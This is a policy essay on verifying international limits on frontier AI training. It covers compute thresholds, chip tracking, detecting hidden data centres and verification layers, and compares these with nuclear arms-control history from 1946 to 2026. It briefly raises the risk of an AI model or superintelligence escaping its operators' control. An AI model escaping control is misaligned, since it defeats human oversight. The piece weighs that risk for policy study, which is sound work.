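| **Wide use** | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States reached many agreements, and checked them through intelligence or restricted inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. |

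The best-documented case in the dead zone, the bottom right-hand corner, is the attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons. Washington and Moscow held three unsuccessful rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites. Relations between the superpowers were also getting worse, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and that the same governments signed a missile treaty in 1979.

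Five cases is a small sample, and the ratings are the judgement of two scholars with a theory to test. The result is also hard to apply to AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors, electricity and communications. They predicted at the end of the paper that AI would fall into the dead zone, and developed the claim at length in their 2025 chapter in Kreps and colleagues' collection. But in the same chapter they describe AI as an enabling technology, much like electricity, so their 2023 rule would have excluded it from the data set.

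The extension may still be right. Most of the technologies they left out are widely used and hard to sort into military and civilian, and no agreement limits any of them. But they explain that states had little to gain from limiting technologies such as electricity. Frontier AI is an unusual enabling technology because many of the people who build it are afraid of it, and the data set has no close precedent for that.

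In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless suggested that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess, and accepted that states could then respond only after the damage was done. They later proposed an "AI cartel" whose members would audit one another's military systems for the agreed markers and sell military AI only to countries that adopted the same standards. The cartel is modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that sets conditions on nuclear exports. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join because governments are large customers and a company would rather help write the rules than be shut out of the market.

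They also say the cartel would fail if the first state to reach artificial general intelligence gained an overwhelming advantage, if anyone could profit much or for long from a secret lead, or if the rules exposed valuable company secrets. It would therefore fail in the world that Aschenbrenner expects. The cartel would also do little about the danger that a model might escape its operators' control, since a clearly labelled model can escape as easily as any other. The plan aims to keep a military rivalry legible, which is useful, but not to slow it down.

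### What outsiders can see

A limit on very large training runs is another way round the dead zone. It would apply to civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. They would instead need to tell a large training run from other uses of the same chips, and the physical side of AI makes parts of that task easier.

A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Vaynman and Volpe, by contrast, write that AI has no such choke points, and cite the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek despite American export controls. Both descriptions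 are partly right, because very few companies can make the chips but many organisations already own some.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs: tracking new chips into monitored buildings, making sure monitored chips do nothing forbidden, and finding hidden chips. They think tracking is feasible because few factories make the chips, and that inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site if necessary, but finding hidden chips is the weak point.

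Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would match their computing power. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one study, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment at a site equivalent to 1,000 H100s looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and a site equivalent to 100 fits in a 12-metre container. These descriptions apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may do better than the public research that Koopmanschap and Barten used.

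Whether this is good enough depends on the compute threshold, meaning the amount of computation above which an agreement forbids or regulates a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals, whose thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a thousandfold difference. By a rough calculation that assumes an H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy 100,000 chips for more than nine months, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ would take 1,000 chips about a month, in a building that would not stand out in satellite images.

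The ceiling of 10²⁴ comes from Scher and colleagues, who want to stop superintelligence and so set the limit low. Their agreement would enforce it by moving chips into monitored facilities rather than relying on satellites, and monitoring would start at clusters the size of 16 H100s. If every new chip went straight into such a facility, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But tracking chips in such small numbers would reach far into the economy, the kind of intrusion that integration was supposed to make unacceptable.

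### Six layers of verification

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to find out. They call these layers because one may catch a violation that another misses. They designed the layers for uses of thousands of chips over several months, and consulted 18 experts on how the layers might work.

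| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a protected record of the work they do, for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but not secure enough against a determined state |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips, and verifiers compare it with what the operator declared | Technical and security problems remain |
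| Power meters and other sensors | Verifiers re-run some of the declared work and check that the total matches the electricity used | Technical problems remain, and verifiers need a computing cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Ready, but of uncertain effect |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Ready, but of uncertain effect |
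| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | In use already, but hard for third parties to check |

The chip-based layers mostly help verifiers account for how an operator's chips were used. The operator declares everything its chips have done, and verifiers rerun a sample of that work to check the declaration. If they can account for nearly all of the available computing time, too little unaccounted time remains for a forbidden training run. The verifiers do not have to read the operator's messages or understand its research.

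Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour a simpler restriction for some sites. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chip answering users' questions sends out only a little text. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. The group could keep serving customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

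Most of the other technical methods were years away when they wrote. They estimated that one secure device for monitoring chips could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing hardware. Progress since then has been real but small in scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 post by a hardware engineering company that works on such tools, describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, while a frontier run uses thousands of chips. It also describes a test bed at another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes its findings, including the failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for a network tap, but the design is still a schematic and does not deal with undeclared data centres.

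Sensors alone would also leave room for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the electricity use of Nvidia chips and calculated how much extra work an operator could conceal. If verifiers had only power readings, the operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machines' declared capacity. If they could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell as low as 6%. That would be a good result for an agreement with a high computing threshold. But if the same proportion held in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the hidden 6% could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about five days.

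Scher and Thiergart nevertheless think that governments could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras straight away. Choussat and Khoja's proposal for inspectors inside AI companies also relies on access in place of technology. This approach counters the claim that verification is technically impossible, but it raises Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off again. The methods that would reveal least still need work, so an agreement signed in the next year or two would depend on giving foreign inspectors physical access, and would face that trade-off at close to its worst.

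How serious this problem is depends on what the parties want to check. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, suggest starting with narrow claims that someone can confirm or refute. They also find that the methods vary in maturity. Confirming that a company ran an agreed safety test on a particular model is much easier than confirming that nobody in a large country is training a forbidden one. Even then, inspectors can establish only that the test took place and what the score was, because the science of testing is too young for a good score to prove that a model is safe. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear inspections, in which experts can take a physical measurement and agree on what it means.

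### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Mark Daley, a professor and the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, doubts that better tools will bring agreement closer, as proponents of verification research usually assume. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a fairly modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The purpose would be to avoid surprises, and neither country would have to stop anything.

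Even this could get caught in what he calls a feedback loop. A government worries about what its rival could infer from the monitoring data, so it restricts the data. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which worries the first government even more.

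AI speeds this up. Software that can spot a forbidden training run in a mass of records can also infer other things from them. Routine reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is in an emergency. The data will still exist when analysts have better AI, so a cautious government also has to consider what its rival might learn from them years later. In Coe and Vaynman's framework, better analysis helps the monitor get enough information to detect violations, but it can also reduce how much the monitored country can safely reveal.

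Daley adds that no instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, and both numbers were political judgements. The parties to an AI agreement would have to make similar judgements about how large a hidden run the monitors must be able to catch, how quickly, and with what probability. Someone who wants the agreement to fail can always describe another way to cheat.

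He acknowledges that his remedies are partial. Monitoring systems should be "filterable", meaning that they separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what information has left the building. Researchers have shown how to do this in a few limited tasks, but not against a hostile state. He also wants the two countries to jointly test possible ways of cheating before they negotiate, so that opponents cannot produce a new technical objection each time a deal is close. Similar joint work on underground nuclear tests took two decades, and AI would need it much sooner.

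The loop is plausible, and parts of it have happened before in nuclear negotiations. But Daley does not show that it must run until nothing is left. It stops if either government decides that it has enough evidence, which is more likely when little is at stake in each violation. A state that hid a training run under his agreement would gain some surprise, but it would gain much more by hiding one while its rival had stopped training altogether. As in the earlier example, ordinary intelligence can provide the monitoring needed when the prize is small, while a large prize requires inspectors everywhere.

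### A threshold that wears out

Even if two governments agreed on a threshold and could enforce it, the threshold would start to lose its meaning at once, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability halved every year, a run that required 100,000 chips at the start would need 10,000 after a little more than three years and 1,000 after less than seven. The facility housing them would shrink from one that everyone could see to one that could be mistaken for a supermarket. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

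The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring in more sites, companies and countries. They could also try to slow the research that makes training more efficient, as Scher and colleagues propose. Research needs far less equipment than a large training run, so monitors would have to focus more on what people are working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to do this and acknowledges that such studies could also guide evaders.

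A party could also cheat by splitting a training run between several small sites. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be the usual way to break an agreement, even though legal runs would probably stay in a few large data centres. They think monitors might have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips, and would rather track the chips themselves than look for suspicious buildings.

Training is also no longer the only source of new abilities. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it work on a problem for longer, which uses more computation each time someone runs it. Daley points out that this can add capabilities without a new training run, and he considers training compute reasonable to monitor in the near term but not permanently. Scher and colleagues would cover part of the gap with a separate, lower limit on further training of a finished model. Limiting how people run models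 is harder, because monitors would have to know where every copy is. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, in a secure, closely monitored data centre.

That cannot work for a model whose weights are already public. Anyone who has downloaded one can copy it, train it further and run it, and no treaty can recall it. An agreement could forbid future releases of stronger models. But if it froze the most capable models while developers elsewhere kept publishing theirs, anyone could soon download a model as good as the frozen ones. A pact between the United States and China would therefore need the cooperation of every country whose companies can train models close to the frontier, or at least some control over the chips those companies use.

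That control is weaker than the small number of chip factories suggests. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It could match only about 15% of the total to particular buildings, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work would identify most of the remaining owners but might still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Many of these are probably in ordinary commercial use, and others may have been smuggled past export controls. Tracking new chips from the factory would not help an inspector find either kind, because they left the factory years ago. This hidden stock can keep growing until tracking begins. After that, it would matter less each year as the chips wore out and fell behind newer ones.

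## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1946

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to destroy them and to put the most dangerous atomic activities under an international authority. Proposals to put advanced AI under international control have no closer precedent. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

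Scientists had suggested international control before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Moscow about the project and start talks before an arms race began. Neither took his advice. After Hiroshima the idea gained official support, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission.

### Ownership instead of inspection

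In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position. Most of the ideas came from its consultants, who included David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, came out in March.

The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, sets out their reasons. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to follow uranium from the mine onwards and guess what its owners intended. They would need to know as much as the people they were watching, and few good scientists would want to work as policemen. Each country would also suspect the others of secret work, which would give it a reason to start its own.

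The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a UN body that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. A country that operated such a plant itself would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also do research, so that a country that cheated could not get ahead through a discovery of its own. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed would be very hard to turn into bomb material. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would gain a great advantage by seizing the ones on its soil if the system collapsed.

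In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, atomic energy had low distinguishability, meaning that its civilian and military uses were hard to tell apart. The consultants proposed forbidding countries to do the dangerous work at all, so that nobody would have to distinguish between the two. A cap on all large AI training runs would work the same way.

### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. After mining executives complained to him about international ownership of the mines, he replaced it with looser control. His main addition was penalties for any state that built a bomb or took over the Authority's work. Permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape them. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology*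 (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the plan's lessons for technologies such as AI, the penalties could include atomic attack. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the new system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, a UN committee would study how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have had to disarm before anyone had agreed how to inspect the Soviet Union.

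In October a committee of the commission's scientists reported that it saw no technical reason why control could not work. In December ten of the commission's 12 members approved a report that largely followed the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote did not ensure the plan's adoption, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

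### Why it failed

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, blamed the order of the plan's steps, which began with a survey of uranium and thorium deposits. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, Wallace argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its ores and of its scientific progress. It would have to give up both at the start, and the United States could then decide whether to continue. *Pravda* asked why the Americans should be allowed to keep making bombs for most of the transition.

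The United States wanted this order partly because it had sent most of its wartime army home and relied on the bomb to offset much larger Soviet forces. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, warned that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Acheson wanted to use the early stages to find out whether other countries would keep their word. Each side preferred an order that protected itself but endangered the other. Because only the United States had the bomb, it was hard to design any transition that would protect both.

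The quarrel over the veto received more attention than it deserved. Wallace and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the rest could punish it or go to war regardless of what the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, and he could not easily back down.

Baruch's team preferred no deal to a compromise because they thought the United States would stay ahead for decades. General Leslie Groves, who had led the bomb project, expected the American monopoly to last about 20 years, partly because he was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium. Bush and the chemist James Conant had estimated three or four years, which was about right. Groves could dismiss his critics by saying that they did not know the secret facts, and Truman believed him. Secrecy misled the armed forces too. In January 1946 American planners drew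 up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

Soviet secrecy was at least as large an obstacle. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, thought the regime was especially afraid of outsiders seeing how weak the country was after the war. Inspectors might also have found targets for an attack, a reasonable fear when several American generals favoured a preventive war and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one. Zaidi and Dafoe see this as a case of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off. They find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied Washington without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Openness would also have revealed how few bombs the Americans had, which they wanted to hide.

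The Soviet position did soften a little. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed, according to cables described in the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center). But in the later talks Soviet negotiators accepted only periodic inspections of declared plants and offered almost nothing on how to find hidden ones, which was what the Americans most wanted to know.

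Espionage is a weaker explanation. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had obtained atomic information in North America, and public support for international control fell. The scandal probably hardened the American terms, but the United States still made its offer four months later. Historians disagree about how much the spying changed American policy. The spying also made the offer less valuable to Moscow, which was already getting some of the promised knowledge from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

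The remaining possibility is that neither government wanted a deal. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on a bomb whatever happened in the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had also lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. I find this the most convincing explanation, because both governments kept working on bombs throughout the talks. Historians have had less evidence to work with on the Soviet side.

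If Stalin would have refused any terms, the plan's failure cannot show whether a better order of steps would have persuaded a more willing government. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes, and doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's early death, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or two superpowers with equal forces.

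### An offer without an agreement

Supporters of international control over AI can reply that the world's strongest country did adopt a radical plan as official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe find it "amazing" that the debate got so far. They attribute this to fear of the bomb, the shock of the war, the creation of new international institutions and the prestige of the atomic scientists. The episode is good evidence that a leading state can propose to give up a monopoly on a dangerous technology.

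But the offer required little of the United States, which would have surrendered nothing important until other countries had opened up. Much of the support came from people such as Baruch, who dropped the idea once Moscow rejected their terms. The public was divided too. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

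Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial measures may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly, and cites the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as an example. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Gromyko did object on those grounds, and called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". But as Baruch replied, countries give up some sovereignty in every treaty. They were more likely to accept a loss that was smaller and more equal. Washington and Moscow signed their first nuclear arms control treaty in 1963, when both had large arsenals and neither had to disarm first.

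### Who goes first with AI

The problem of sequence also arises with AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty to halt superintelligence, Scher (2025) proposes an international body, modelled on the atomic agency, to monitor AI chips and enforce the treaty's limits on training and research. Nobody would have to destroy anything like an arsenal, so the leader in AI would risk less than the United States would have under Gromyko's plan.

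Finding the chips, however, would be much like Baruch's survey of ores. China would have to reveal how many it had, including any it had obtained despite American export controls, and the United States could then walk away from the deal. The two countries could reduce this risk by opening a few sites at a time, each in return for similar access. They would also have less to reveal than the Soviet Union did, because the largest data centres are already visible by satellite.

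A halt would also preserve the American lead, and Beijing might object to it as *Pravda* objected to the bombs that America would keep making. But the gap is much smaller now. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, whereas in 1946 only America had the bomb. Groves's mistake is also relevant to Dodge and Hochberg's advice to reject a treaty and race ahead. A government that rejects a deal because it expects to stay ahead should be sure of its estimate, and the officials with the most secret information may not have the most accurate one.

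Private companies make international control harder to achieve for AI than it was for atomic energy. In 1946 governments controlled nearly everything important to atomic energy, yet mining executives still helped weaken the plan. AI companies have far more to lose from international control, and governments depend on their expertise.

The largest uncertainty is whether either government would want a deal. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. Scher argues that superintelligence is different because, if it escaped control, it would also destroy the country that built it. Two governments that believed this would have a reason to cooperate that Stalin lacked. But Baruch's audience had seen what the bomb did to two cities, and his plan still failed.

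### Who decides when it ends

Baruch wanted to make breaking the agreement too dangerous to try. Finke would instead let a state leave an AI agreement legally in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members should have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Allowing withdrawal avoids the dispute over punishment and the veto, but gives the remaining members only four months' warning when a rival leaves.

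Deciding when an agreement has achieved its purpose is harder. The Acheson–Lilienthal report gave no date for the United States to stop making bombs, so the Soviet Union had to trust the Americans to decide that control was working. Finke examined past treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement. The proposal for AI is a five-year limit on the computing power used in training. During that time, a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the limit. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire.

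Under a fixed term, the side that is behind would at least not have to wait indefinitely for the leader's permission. But if companies expected the agreement to lapse, they could spend its last months preparing to race again. The country with the most chips would then start ahead. The consultants of 1946 wanted to prevent this kind of advantage by spreading atomic plants among several countries.

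## Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, 1963 to 2026

The Baruch Plan tried to settle every question of nuclear control at once, but the treaties that Washington and Moscow later signed each dealt with a much smaller problem. They began in 1963 with a partial ban on nuclear tests, which each could check without the other's help. Inspectors did not start visiting missile bases until 1988.

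| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Its own instruments | Still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and other national technical means | The United States left in 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | The same | Its five-year term ended in 1977 |
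| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, exchanges of data and inspections | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Satellites, exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in February 2026 |

### A test ban without inspectors

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made nuclear war seem a real possibility to both governments. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks arms control needed a scare that serious to begin, and sees nothing comparable in recent relations between the great powers. Secrecy helped end the crisis. Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and only eight other American officials knew about the agreement. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, points out that most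 of the later nuclear treaties also depended on secret talks, because leaders who compromise with an enemy in public make it easier for opponents at home to attack them.

By early 1963 the two governments were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Either could detect an explosion in the air, under water or in space from a distance, but underground tests were harder to identify because seismometers could not always tell them from earthquakes. The United States therefore demanded seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. American analysts thought Moscow was mainly afraid of revealing targets. In a 1963 paper that Coe and Vaynman cite, they noted that inspectors might learn things that would help in a first strike on Soviet forces.

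The Americans worried more about cheating. Daley's example is cavity decoupling, or setting off a bomb inside a large underground hole to muffle its signal. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how hard it would be to dig such a hole in secret. Opponents of a complete ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and what a cheat would risk if caught.

The treaty they signed in August 1963 did not cover underground tests, so it needed no inspectors. It ended the radioactive fallout from American and Soviet testing, which had alarmed the public. It did much less to slow the arms race, since both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

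### From the failed freeze to the limits of 1972

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' bombers, missile defences, and medium- and long-range missiles at their existing numbers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused because it had far fewer long-range missiles and a freeze would have kept it behind. It also objected to the inspections, which would have had to cover its space programme. American intelligence had located the main Soviet space launch sites by 1962, but, as Vaynman and Volpe explain, the Soviets used the same boosters and launch facilities for space flights and missiles.

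An American official later said that inspecting each other's stocks, as Washington had proposed, was "really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians". American officials feared that Soviet inspectors would learn about US warheads and the devices that helped them get past defences. Coe and Vaynman find that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame. A public offer to open AI laboratories to inspectors would therefore be weak evidence that a government was willing to do so.

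Eight years later the two countries did agree on a limited freeze, the SALT I interim agreement, which capped the number of launchers for long-range missiles. No inspectors checked compliance, but each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its weapons from them.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. They point out that the negotiators limited silos and submarines because satellites could count these reliably, but not the missiles themselves. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the fact that silos no longer looked like space launch pads. They cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that distinguished Soviet missiles from space rockets by their designs and launch sites, and did not attribute this to better cameras. A third explanation is that the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so a freeze would no longer leave it far behind.

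All three conditions changed between 1964 and 1972, so comparing the two negotiations cannot show which mattered most. The answer would be useful for AI because governments can invest in better monitoring and ask companies to keep military and civilian computing apart. But if parity mattered most, the leader in AI could only wait for its rival to catch up or offer terms that did not lock in its own lead.

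Limiting launchers also had a drawback, because it left both sides free to put several warheads on each missile, and they did. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986. A limit on AI chips would encourage the same response, since developers can find ways to get more out of each chip.

### Why both camps in Washington accepted the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, which part of the American government badly wanted. In 1967 President Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that an unrestrained race in missiles and missile defences would bring "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples". Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, had promised voters some form of missile defence. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, believed that American electronics and computers would produce a much better system than the Soviets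 could build, and proposed a dozen sites.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) explains how Laird came to support strict limits. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of his missile-defence system, and the vice-president's vote saved it. Laird concluded that Congress would not pay for much more, and began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviets to whatever Congress would allow at home. State Department officials wanted low limits because they thought missile defences made war more likely, since a country that expected to block retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

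In 1970 Congress seemed more willing to pay for defences around missile fields, and the Pentagon changed its position, asking for four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviets insisted on equal numbers, and the treaty allowed two sites each, which the parties later reduced to one. Laird's side still got some of what it wanted, since research could continue and either party could leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The United States used that clause to withdraw thirty years later. Some officials had seen the treaty as a way to hold the Soviets back until American technology and politics were ready.

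The treaty won support from Americans who disagreed about the danger. Some thought missile defences were harmful, and others thought the United States would win a race later but could not afford one now. A limit on AI might attract a similar mixture of supporters, including people who care only about beating China, but their support would last only as long as they thought the limit was helping them.

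### Missiles destroyed under inspection, 1987

In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Perkovich writes that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who persuaded Reagan, did so partly because Congress would more readily fund new weapons for an administration that seemed interested in arms control. Six years later, to general surprise, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted.

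The missiles were dangerous because they were fast. The Soviet SS-20 could hit targets across Europe, and the Soviets feared that the American Pershing II could kill their leaders in Moscow with hardly any warning. A ban needed inspections because both missiles moved on vehicles, often at night, and satellites could not count them reliably.

The United States at first demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. As a deal came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right and might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Officials nicknamed the American demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all, and the United States eventually decided that it could not accept inspections on the terms it had proposed.

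The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that had made the SS-20 and would go on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages. Unless American inspectors looked inside every missile that left the factory, the Soviets could keep making SS-20s, but looking inside would teach the Americans a great deal about the SS-25.

The solution came from work that began in late 1983, when the first round of talks had broken down and there was little prospect of a treaty. The Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor a factory's gates, and Sandia later built a full-scale demonstration site. The eventual device X-rayed a missile inside its canister to check the size of its second stage, which differed between the two types. Everyone understood that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but the Americans considered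 the remaining risk acceptable. The Soviets later complained that the machine's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how much inspections would harm them. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about forces in Europe, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that foreign inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that opposition to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide Soviet failings. Coe and Vaynman add that inspections could help Gorbachev monitor his own military. By 1987 the Soviets were offering access inside missile factories, although the Americans wanted only to watch the gates. Less than a month before signing, the two sides were still arguing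 about which American sites to exempt.

By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Soviet Union, which had more, destroyed 1,846, and the United States destroyed 846. Both rivals accepted intrusive inspections for the sake of a ban. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice, and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country.

AI companies and governments may also keep some secrets mainly to avoid embarrassment, and a leader who wanted better control over a country's laboratories might welcome inspectors. But the missiles were easier to monitor than AI. Each had to leave the factory through a gate, and inspectors could identify the banned type with a measurement that both sides understood. Nobody has found an equally simple measurement to tell a dangerous AI model from a permitted one. The treaty also depended on Gorbachev, whose predecessors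 had rejected similar inspections for decades.

### New START and what followed it

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, cut long-range weapons and added more inspections. New START, which replaced it in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, though each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry.

The two countries exchanged figures on their forces, base by base, twice a year. They gave every missile and bomber an identification number and notified each other when they moved one. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and their hosts opened its front end and showed them the warheads under covers. The inspectors could then check the number of warheads against the declaration without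 seeing their design. The proposals for rerunning a sample of a data centre's declared work use the same method.

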